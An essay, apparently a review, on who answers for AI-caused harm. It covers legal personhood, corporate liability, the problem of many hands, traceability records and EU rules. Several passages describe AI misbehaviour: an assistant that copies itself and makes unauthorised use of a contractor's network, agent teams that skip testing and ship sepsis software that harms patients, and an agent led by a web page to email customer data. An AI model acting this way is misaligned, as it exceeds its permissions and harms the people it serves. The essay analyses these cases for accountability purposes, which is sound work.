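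Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that offers to speed up a user's home internet connection. The user taps "Yes", and the assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which query models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and nobody claims ownership of the one that approved the connection.

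To deal with such cases, they distinguish two tasks. *Thin identification* connects each action to the human behind it, much as banks must connect payments to customers. *Thick identification* picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals.

They use a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why goals matter. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and a court must punish both.

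It is unclear whether copies of a model share one goal or each have only the goal of completing their own task. If they share a goal, closing a single conversation does little to hinder that goal, because the other copies can carry on. If each copy's only goal is to complete its own task, penalizing the model next month would not deter a copy that finishes today. Thin identification avoids this problem because it only requires finding a person.

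### Legal personhood as a bundle

A fine can punish only an entity that owns something, and an AI system cannot legally own anything unless it is a *legal person*, an entity that can hold legal rights and duties. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has settled the matter. Human beings are legal persons because of what they are, but the law also creates legal persons in the form of companies, so legislators could presumably create AI persons too.

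*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate. A company can own property, make contracts and be sued, but it can't vote or marry. An AI agent might likewise be sued without having the right to vote, or make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

The paper proposes granting personhood to an AI system when doing so would give victims someone to sue. Its main example is a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. It compares such a program to a ship. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims.

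The comparison may not be enough to support the paper's argument. Alexander and colleagues point out that the US government once brought a case against 422 casks of wine, and that this did not make the casks responsible for anything. Such cases let a court decide what happens to property when the people with an interest in it are absent or unknown. So a court might be able to seize a program's money and servers without making the program a legal person.

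Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have a different reason for giving AI systems property. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, they argued in 2024 that property would give AI systems something to lose, so they could be deterred by sanctions, as people and companies are. In a later article with Yonathan Arbel, they add that if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could punish Walmart but not the employee. The employee knows what he is planning and can simply choose not to do it, while Walmart would have to watch everyone.

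Arbel and colleagues propose the *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI agents run. Each official action carries a digital certificate that connects it to the company and, through the company, to its owners. The company holds the money and computing power that its agents need to pursue their goals. The agents in charge have a reason to check which other agents can act in the company's name, since a bad choice could waste these resources or lead to a lawsuit. Companies that check badly should eventually run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with coherent goals, which would achieve thick identification.

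This might work in the long run, but victims would bear some of the losses when companies fail. Krook thinks that the A-corp still leaves gaps and that the law must also consider the user's liability. Another weakness is in the Walmart comparison, because an employee has savings and a life outside Walmart to lose, while an A-corp has only what its owners leave in it.

The main worry about AI personhood is that it could help companies avoid liability. A company could, for example, put a risky system into a separate legal person and leave victims to sue that. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for robots, possibly as "electronic persons", and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, For, and By the People*, also opposed the idea, although they did not consider it absurd (Philosophical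 Disquisitions, *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?*, 2017). They argued that earlier legal fictions of this kind had led to abuse, and that the difficulty of holding electronic persons accountable outweighs the moral interests that personhood might protect.

Abbott and Sarch also decide against punishing AI systems. One of their concerns is *rights creep*, the tendency of legal persons to gain more rights over time, as US companies have done with political spending and religious objections. They would prefer to assign each AI system a *Responsible Person*. By default, this would be the manufacturer or supplier if the system is a commercial product, and the owner, developer or user if it is not. The Responsible Person would face criminal penalties for negligent supervision. A company that chose one of its own staff would have to choose an executive, so that a junior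 employee could not take the blame.

### An agent with a small bond

Suppose a small logistics firm registers an AI agent as a legal person. The agent books refrigerated transport, and the law requires it to hold a bond of $100,000, which the firm provides. The agent books an unrefrigerated lorry for a load of vaccines, and $2 million worth of them spoil. The customer sues the agent and wins. The bond covers $100,000 of the loss, which leaves $1.9 million uncovered.

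The table shows who bears the rest if the firm has $800,000 that a court can reach. In two versions, the law also requires insurance that pays up to $1 million.

| Rule | Firm pays | Insurer pays | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent is liable | $0 | $0 | $1.9 million |
| Only the agent is liable, with insurance | $0 | $1 million | $900,000 |
| The firm is liable too | $800,000 | $0 | $1.1 million |
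| The firm is liable too, with insurance | $800,000 | $1 million | $100,000 |

If only the agent is liable and there is no insurance, the arrangement closely resembles the Roman *peculium*, which capped an owner's liability at the value of the slave's fund. The firm loses the bond but keeps any profits it has already withdrawn, and it can register a new agent the next day. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this to a "phoenix company", which business owners set up to escape an old company's debts. The paper suggests banning operators from replacing a sanctioned agent or putting the replacement on probation, both of which work by restricting the firm.

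The cap also makes safety less valuable to the firm. Suppose a $50,000 monitoring system would cut the chance of this accident from 10% to 1%. On average, it would save $180,000 worth of vaccines but only $9,000 of the bond, so the firm has little financial reason to buy it.

Courts can sometimes make owners pay the debts of a company they have abused, which lawyers call *piercing the corporate veil*. Abbott and Sarch mention this as a remedy when a company has too little money to pay its victims. It may not help the customer here, because the firm provided exactly the bond the law required.

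A better rule would let the customer sue the firm as well as the agent. If the firm is liable only for negligence, the customer must show that the firm was careless, perhaps because it never tested the agent on refrigerated goods. Otherwise, the firm pays nothing beyond the bond. Under strict liability, the customer would not need to prove carelessness, but the firm could still run out of money. The customer might then seek compensation from the company that developed the agent, which probably has more money.

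The bond is most useful when there is no firm to sue. If the owner has died and the agent has kept itself running, the customer gets $100,000 instead of nothing. But somebody must first register the agent and provide the bond, and people who want to hide their connection to an agent are unlikely to do either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring agents to register before they can take part in the economy, and having the providers of the underlying models check each agent's credentials. This would be hard to enforce against an agent that runs a freely downloadable model on its own servers.

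## Many contributors and the company as the party that answers

Harm done by an AI system can seldom be traced clearly to one firm or one person inside it, which makes it harder to hold a firm liable. In the driverless-car example, one team chose the recorded examples, another trained the software, a supplier built the cameras and a manager set the release date. Philosophers call this the problem of *many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no single contribution seems to merit blame. Unlike Matthias's responsibility gap, which arises only with machines that learn, this problem can arise with any machine.

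The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims about reliability. One operator missed an overdose because the machine produced so many cryptic error messages that she had learned to ignore them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing might not have been fatal without the others.

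### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed "many hands" as the first of four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, applied the list to machine learning.

| Barrier | What happens | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Nobody controls the whole of development | A small company adapts a model that a large company trained |
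| Bugs | People treat errors as a natural hazard of software | Developers excuse a missed tumour because no model is perfectly accurate |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine and stop asking about the humans | A company attributes a harmful result to randomness in training |
| Ownership without liability | Companies keep the property rights and disclaim the harm | A developer cites trade secrets to keep auditors out |

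Companies can combine these excuses. Suppose a system for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate, as its developers promised. If it misses a tumour, they can say the error falls within the expected 6%. If someone objects that this doesn't excuse an individual death, they can call that error a bug. Both answers leave out that somebody decided 94% was good enough.

The problem of many hands is a real obstacle to finding out what happened, while the other three barriers are mostly excuses that a court or regulator can reject. Even this obstacle may be smaller than it looks, since Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through a borrowed model as a solvable technical problem. They also recommend strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, so that victims don't suffer because the supply chain is confusing.

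Nguyen and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that some arrangements make accountability unachievable however hard people try, because nobody involved can explain the conduct, submit to judgment and face consequences. This argument is convincing when the only identifiable actor is an AI agent, but less so when a company built or deployed the system, since the company can do all three. But they also point out that some organisations benefit from arrangements in which nobody has to answer for harm. A company chooses how to divide its work and what records to keep, so the problem of many hands partly results from its own design decisions.

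### Making everyone responsible

One response is to stop looking for the guilty contribution. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers harms that result from many actions, none of them wrong in itself. If responsibility depends on intention, nobody is responsible for such a harm, because Alice intended only her part and Bob only his. Floridi starts from the harm instead:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
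2. Identify the network of people, organisations and programs that caused it.
3. Hold every member of the network fully responsible by default, but excuse any who can show that they were not involved.
4. Correct the outcome, and repeat the process until it is acceptable.

The third step resembles both strict liability and the training of neural networks, in which an error in the output leads to adjustments throughout the network. Floridi assigns full responsibility to every contributor, so each of 200 people would bear all of it instead of half a per cent. Everyone must also know the rule in advance, so that they restrain themselves and one another.

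Floridi illustrates the idea with two Dutch cases. Dutch law let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three riders responsible, including the two who had been riding legally until the third joined them, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. The law also let up to three boats moor side by side on one river. When a fourth tied up beside three others in 1931, the court held only the fourth responsible, since the others could not easily have moved.

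The difference between these cases is more useful than the default rule. A contractor who labels pictures for the driverless car is like a moored boat because she cannot stop the launch, while the manager who could have postponed it is like a cyclist. Floridi accepts that responsibility might vary with a person's ability to prevent the harm, and that defying the boss is harder for a young employee than for a successful executive. But once courts make these allowances, they excuse most of the network and hold only those with authority responsible.

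Floridi also expects that the more people are responsible, the more likely some of them are to call for caution. Psychologists who study bystanders have found the opposite tendency, *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same tendency in teams of AI agents.

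### Naming a safety lead

In one experiment, AI agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. They could not meet both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to meet the safety goal would bring the average cost to $1,445.

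In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In others, a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

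Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not help, and a group chat helped only some models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, which is close to Floridi's proposal, also failed. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked for three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification for the whole team.

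Teams may have scored lower because they were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference fell to 4 points after accounting for whether any agent had tested the system, discovered harm and attempted a fix.

However, a Claude model identified these behaviours from the transcripts with access to the result of each run, which may have influenced its judgments. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender. People in a company have careers and loyalties that AI agents lack, so the findings may not apply to them.

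The safety lead had no salary, reputation or freedom to lose, so fear of punishment cannot explain its effect. The lead had a clear duty and the power to carry it out. This supports the traceability view to some extent, since changing the division of work made the product safer without threatening anyone. But someone first had to want a safe product enough to appoint the safety lead.

### The nearest human

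A safety lead who has the duty but not the power is in a much worse position. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the cooling water, and then a valve stuck open. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

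Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they were acting on incorrect information from a badly designed control room. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish's complaint is that people concentrated on the operators' mistakes and overlooked those of the designers, managers and regulators.

A person who supervises a car that mostly drives itself is in a similar position. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the backup operator but not the company. Manufacturers can also blame customers for misuse that a confusing interface or a misleading name encouraged. Cooper and colleagues give Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

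Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested how people divide blame when a human and a machine share control of a car that kills a pedestrian. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one, whether human or machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

So people blame the nearest human mainly when that human has also made a mistake. Backup drivers often will have, because people are bad at paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Experimenters also tell participants who made which mistake, but after a real crash the company has most of the evidence about the software's mistake, while anyone can see that the driver was looking at a phone.

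Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that national safety rules may work better than lawsuits. Any such leniency would matter less if courts decided separately whether the driver was negligent and whether the car was defective, since one finding does not rule out the other.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a more ambitious claim about shared control. They argue that, for some groups of humans and AI agents, no division of responsibility can satisfy four conditions, which they call axioms:

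1. *Attributability*: people or AI agents can bear responsibility for an outcome only if their actions affected it.
2. *Foreseeability bound*: nobody's share of responsibility can be greater than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one share must be larger than some minimum.
4. *Completeness*: the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to feedback loops. In a hospital, for example, a diagnostic program might inform a treatment program, and a doctor might review the treatment recommendations and then send updates back to the diagnostic program. Let *a* be the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in the loop, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the product of two numbers. The first measures how often the agent takes actions its human supervisor would not approve, and the second measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

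In this model, some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, where *a* is autonomy. The responsibility shares of *n* members can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 100% whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. For three members and an autonomy of 0.7, the maximum is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The hospital in Tibebu and Shemtaga's example has an autonomy of 0.175, well below the three-member threshold of 0.667.

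The conditions fit real organisations badly. If a driver runs a red light knowing that there is a 2% chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone, people would hold her fully responsible because she had no good reason to take the risk. Under the foreseeability bound, she would bear at most 2% of the responsibility, and most of the remaining 98% would belong to nobody, even though no AI was involved.

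Completeness is also doubtful, because one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. If two people rob a bank together, each is guilty of the whole robbery. Under the rule of *joint and several liability*, an injured person can collect all of the damages from any one of several wrongdoers. The theorem's threshold also rises from 0.5 for a loop of two members to 0.9 for a loop of ten, which implies that responsibility is easier to allocate in larger loops, whereas the problem of many hands suggests that it is harder.

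The most serious difficulty is that only members of the loop can bear responsibility for these outcomes. This excludes the hospital managers, even though they created the loop by buying the programs and connecting them. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which shows that their model is consistent but not that it describes any real hospital. They also note that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires the group as a whole, rather than each responsible individual, to have caused the outcome. Courts have long treated companies in roughly this way.

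### The company as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be an agent in its own right, because its judgments can differ from those of its members. Suppose three managers must decide whether to launch a driverless car with a backup driver on board. They agree that the launch is safe only if the detection system and the backup driver are both adequate.

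| Manager | Is detection adequate? | Is the backup driver adequate? | Is it safe to launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one, and the company launches a car that two of its three managers think unsafe. If they vote directly on the launch, the company does not launch the car, but its official position is contradictory because both conditions for a safe launch are met, meeting both is enough, and yet the launch is judged unsafe. In 2002 List and Pettit proved more generally that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgments if it must accept any consistent set of views from each voter, count all voters equally and treat all questions alike.

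Voting on each condition separately is reasonable. Suppose each manager has an independent 80% chance of being right about each condition. If both conditions are adequate, the company launches 80% of the time when it votes on them separately and 70% of the time when it votes on the launch. If one is inadequate, the company wrongly launches 9% of the time when it votes on the conditions separately and 7% when it votes on the launch. A company that cares more about avoiding deaths than delay might prefer to vote on the launch, or give every manager a veto.

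Suppose the car kills someone because the backup driver was inadequate. A misjudged the driver in good faith. C made the same mistake but still thought the launch unsafe, while B was right about everything. According to List and Pettit, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence and can act on its judgment. The company meets these conditions through its procedures. If nobody could hold it responsible, people could organise themselves so that no one had to answer for the harm they did.

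This does not clear the managers entirely. B and C could see where the votes were leading and could have objected, and somebody chose the voting procedure. In a larger company, they might not have had that chance, because one department might approve the detection system and another the staffing without anyone asking whether the whole arrangement was safe. Srinivasan's coding agents made much the same mistake.

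A harder objection is that a company feels nothing, so Sparrow's requirement that a responsible agent be able to suffer would exclude companies as well as machines. Some defenders of the punishability view might accept this and say that only the people inside a company deserve punishment. But Bovens's definition of accountability covers companies, whether or not they are agents in the philosophical sense, because it requires that they can face consequences, not that they can suffer.

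### Vicarious liability and corporate crime

Courts can make a company pay without settling the philosophical question. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer owes damages for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The victim can therefore sue the company instead of an engineer who can't afford the damages. But this does not solve the problem of many hands, because an employee must still have committed a wrong. If every employee took reasonable care, the company is not vicariously liable.

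US federal law extends a similar rule to crime. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway, a company has been criminally liable for an employee's crime if the employee was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In 1987 an appeals court went further and let a jury add together what different employees of a bank knew. In the driverless-car case, one employee might know that the training examples include few dark roads, and another that the car will operate at night. A court could then treat the company as knowing both facts, even though no single employee does. Courts have been more reluctant to establish a guilty intention by combining the mental states of different employees.

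English law used to make it harder to convict a company of manslaughter. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but its prosecution for manslaughter failed because nobody senior enough to represent the company was personally guilty.

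Parliament eventually passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A jury can now convict an organisation if the way it managed its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected, provided senior management played a substantial part in the failure. The penalty is usually a fine. The Act is much closer to List and Pettit's view, because the crime can consist of how the company was organised.

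### Fining firms or charging executives

Prosecutors often avoid taking a company to trial by making a *deferred prosecution agreement*. They file a criminal charge but promise to drop it if the company pays, cooperates and reforms itself over a fixed period. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, made such an agreement in 2024 over a false crash report.

Boeing's agreement with prosecutors shows the strengths and weaknesses of making the company answer for harm. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites these crashes as another case of many hands, with causes including design errors, poor training and the company's culture. In 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the aviation regulator, and agreed to defer the prosecution in return for more than $2.5 billion. About $1.77 billion of this was compensation for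 airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty.

In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. A judge rejected the guilty plea that followed, and in 2025 he dismissed the case at the government's request after a new settlement. The families got money, but no court tried the company for its part in the deaths. Prosecutors charged only one employee, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

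Supporters of fining firms argue that a firm has the money to compensate victims and the power to change its procedures, and that prosecutors don't have to find one guilty person among hundreds. Critics reply that shareholders bear the fine, while the managers who made the decision may have collected their bonuses and left. Fines also have a limited deterrent effect because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. If a firm worth $100 million has a 5% chance of being caught skipping safety tests, its expected loss is at most $5 million, and skipping the tests might save it more than that.

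A prison sentence does not have this problem, and executives cannot pass it on to shareholders. Yet prosecutors usually do not charge individuals in these cases. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that US prosecutors made between 2001 and 2014, and found that they charged individuals in only about a third of the cases. One reason is that the evidence may implicate an engineer who wrote an incriminating email, but not the chief executive who only asked for the product by June. Prosecutors who insist on charging somebody may therefore turn the engineer into a moral crumple zone.

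If guilt depends on knowledge, executives also have a reason not to find out about problems. US food and drug law avoids this by basing guilt on authority. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rodents in a warehouse. He had the power to correct the problem but had not. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. This defence addresses much of Danaher's worry about General Yamashita, who had allegedly lost contact with his troops.

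The president's fine was $250, which may be why so little evidence of fault was enough. Few people would support imprisoning someone on the same evidence. For AI companies, a sensible compromise would be to fine the firm for dangerous procedures and reserve prison for executives who knew about a serious danger or deliberately avoided learning about it.

### Appointing an answerer in advance

Under all these rules, someone must work out after the harm which company or person should answer for it, but legislators can also settle this beforehand. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. This entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to do the job. If the vehicle breaks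 the rules, regulators can demand changes, impose fines, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

The act also generally protects the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the *user-in-charge*, from prosecution for how the car drives itself. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the vehicle. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false safety information, is a crime, and a more serious one if it leads to a death or serious injury. Senior managers who agreed to the offence can face charges too.

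This largely removes the moral crumple zone, except when the car asks the human to take over, because a user-in-charge who fails to respond in time can lose the immunity. Whether the human gets the blame therefore depends on how much warning the car must give. That is a design decision, and regulators need to check it before they authorise the car.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, officers in the state have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. The law sets no fine for these notices, so in that respect they are weaker than an ordinary traffic ticket. But the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend the permits that the companies need to operate. The notices also create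 a record, and 50 of them for the same illegal turn would be good evidence of a software fault.

Both laws work well for cars because a car already needs official permission to use public roads, and regulators can withhold that permission until a company agrees to answer for harm. An AI agent that books refrigerated lorries needs no such permission, so its developer and deployer can each say the other is responsible. Even where the law has named a company, someone still has to find out which of its decisions caused the harm.

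## How a harm is traced to a design decision

Investigators usually start with the injury and work backwards. In the driverless-car example, they would need separate records to learn what the car's sensors picked up before it hit the pedestrian, which software it was running, how the company had tested that software, what dangers the company knew about and who approved the release.

| Record | What it must contain | What investigators can't do without it |
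|---|---|---|
| Event log | Sensor readings, the software's classifications and commands, and any human action, all with times | Tell a failure to detect the pedestrian from a failure to brake for her |
| Software and model version | The exact code, model, settings and instructions in use | Reproduce the failure, or know which tests are relevant |
| Test results | The conditions, the failures and the version under test | Work out whether the company knew of the fault or could have known |
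| Risk assessment | The dangers the company considered and what it did about each | Tell a risk the company accepted from one it overlooked |
| Approval | The version, the evidence available, the date and any conditions | Connect what the company knew to its decision to release |
| Named approver | A person who had the authority to refuse | Question anyone about the decision |

An ordinary log lists events in order, but the order may not show that one event caused another. Suppose an AI agent reads forty web pages and then emails a customer's data to a stranger. The log records when each step happened but not which page, if any, contained an instruction to send the data. *When is logging sufficient* (2025), a paper on digital forensics, proposes judging logs by the questions investigators can answer from them. It argues that causal information is crucial and that conventional logs lack it,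 and suggests a numbering scheme for tracking it.

The version of an AI agent is hard to record because the agent's behaviour depends on its model, its written instructions, its tools and the documents it can search, and any of these can change while the code stays the same. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software and AI systems. None recorded a *digest* of the whole configuration by default. A digest is a short code that a computer calculates from the contents and that changes whenever they do. Of the 27 platforms for AI models and agents, 16 assigned version numbers automatically, but these numbers are not calculated from the contents. On one platform, a customer can change which model answers requests without the deployment getting a new identity.

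The survey grew out of a case in which an automated release system approved a new version based on fourteen test records. The field that should have identified the system under test was empty in all fourteen. The tests may have been good, but nobody could show from the records that they had been run on the released software.

For 14 of the 27 AI platforms, Azarang found no record of who approved a release. One system replaces the name on an entry each time someone edits it, so the name on file may belong to someone who fixed a typo after the approval. He adds that an approval should come after the evidence it rests on, since a manager who signed in March cannot have relied on a test from April. No platform in the survey checks this order.

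These findings concern what platforms record by default, and a careful company can keep better records. But even a perfect approval record doesn't show whether the approver thought about the evidence or just clicked a button.

### What the system did and why people built it that way

With a good log and the right software version, engineers can often reconstruct what a car did, but they may still not know why the company had so few recordings of dark roads. In *Outlining Traceability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2021) argues that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how it came to exist and for what purpose. In the driverless-car example, investigators studying how the software worked might find that it gave the pedestrian a low probability of being a person. They might also find, by studying how it was developed, that a manager cancelled a winter of night-time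 recording to meet the launch date.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* describes records that would help with the second inquiry. They cover the versions of the data, the training settings, the test results and the decision to deploy, along with who changed what, when and why. Software can record who, what and when automatically, but a person has to write down why, and engineers may write little if they expect a lawyer to read it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) criticizes Kroll's approach for naming conditions and tools without giving designers a structured framework to follow as they work.

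Philosophers use "tracing" in a different sense, which has more to do with what people understand than with what they write down. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for keeping a machine under human control. The *tracking* condition requires the machine to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine who

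- understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and the effects it might have, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may legitimately hold its effects against them.

The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose an engineer knows that the car detects objects poorly in the dark but thinks management is responsible for the release, while the manager who accepts that responsibility has no way of learning about the problem. The company could have every record in the table and still fail the tracing condition. A founder who understands the car thoroughly but writes nothing down would pass, although nobody outside the company could check.

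Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent accidents, not only to find someone to blame afterward. This makes their condition more demanding than the traceability view, which a company could satisfy by doing all its tracing after an accident.

### Where the trace runs out

Even with complete records, nobody can trace everything inside a learned model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes *training opacity*, where experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's internal settings, from *inference opacity*, where they cannot say why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. Training opacity is common because training is very sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples.

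Nobody can prove exactly how the shortage of dark roads in the training data led the car to miss this pedestrian. Engineers can add night-time examples, retrain the model and check whether the new one detects her in the original footage. If it does, that is good evidence that the shortage mattered, but not quite proof, because the new model also differs from the old one in many other ways.

This uncertainty is a serious problem for someone who has to prove what caused an injury, but it matters much less for tracing the decision to release the car. Kroll's earlier article, *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), argues that people can always understand software at a higher level, for example through its design and goals. "Always" is too strong if it means explaining every output, but investigators of a release only need to find out how often the car missed people in the dark during tests,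 who knew, and who considered that acceptable.

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth shows how a court can investigate an alleged harm even when the model involved is opaque. Patients allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to end their coverage for nursing and rehabilitation that their doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. According to *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to produce policies, training materials, employees' performance records and documents about its internal AI review board. People can read these without interpreting the model's internal numbers. The performance records, for example, might show whether managers judged staff by how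 closely they followed the program's predictions.

### Crash recorders and crash reports

The patients had to fight for those documents. Some laws try to prevent such fights by requiring companies to keep or report certain records in advance. Most new cars in the United States have an *event data recorder*, which saves a few seconds of data such as speed and braking around a crash. Those data help in judging a human driver, but they don't show how driving software classified the objects in front of the car. California requires more of companies that put driverless cars into public service. Their cars must store the automated system's sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the companies must keep the data for three years.

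Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has also required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or driver assistance was on during the preceding 30 seconds. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and an amendment in June 2025 extended this to five days. The report form has fields for the software version and a description of what happened. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold both from the public as confidential business information. When these are withheld, outsiders don't have the second record in the table.

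Detailed data can make it much easier to trace a harm to a design decision, as it did after Uber's crash in Tempe. But the company usually has the data first, and lawyers for crash victims have accused Tesla of withholding crash data.

### Logs, incidents and risk owners in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has broader requirements for "high-risk" systems, although it leaves road vehicles mostly to separate approval rules. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, high-risk systems include software for sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. The company that provides such a system must design it to log events automatically, and must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also keep technical documentation of the system's design choices, data, testing and risk management for ten years. If the system causes a serious incident, the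 company generally has up to 15 days to report it to the authorities, or 10 if someone has died.

The difference between six months and ten years could matter a good deal, because a job applicant might discover only after a year that the software had been rejecting people like her. By then the company may still have its file on how it designed the software, but not the log of what the software did with her application.

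Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a law passed that year to amend the Act, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The duty to report incidents covers the same high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

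Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a duty to report serious incidents, which took effect in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply with this and their other obligations. Measure 8.1 of the code deals with the last record in the table, the name. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must allocate four responsibilities:

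- *Risk oversight* means supervising how the company manages risk, and might go to a committee of the board.
- *Risk ownership* means managing the risks that come from the company's models, and might go to the head of research.
- *Risk support and monitoring* means helping the risk owners and checking on them, and might go to a chief risk officer.
- *Risk assurance* means giving the board an independent opinion on whether all this works, and might go to internal auditors.

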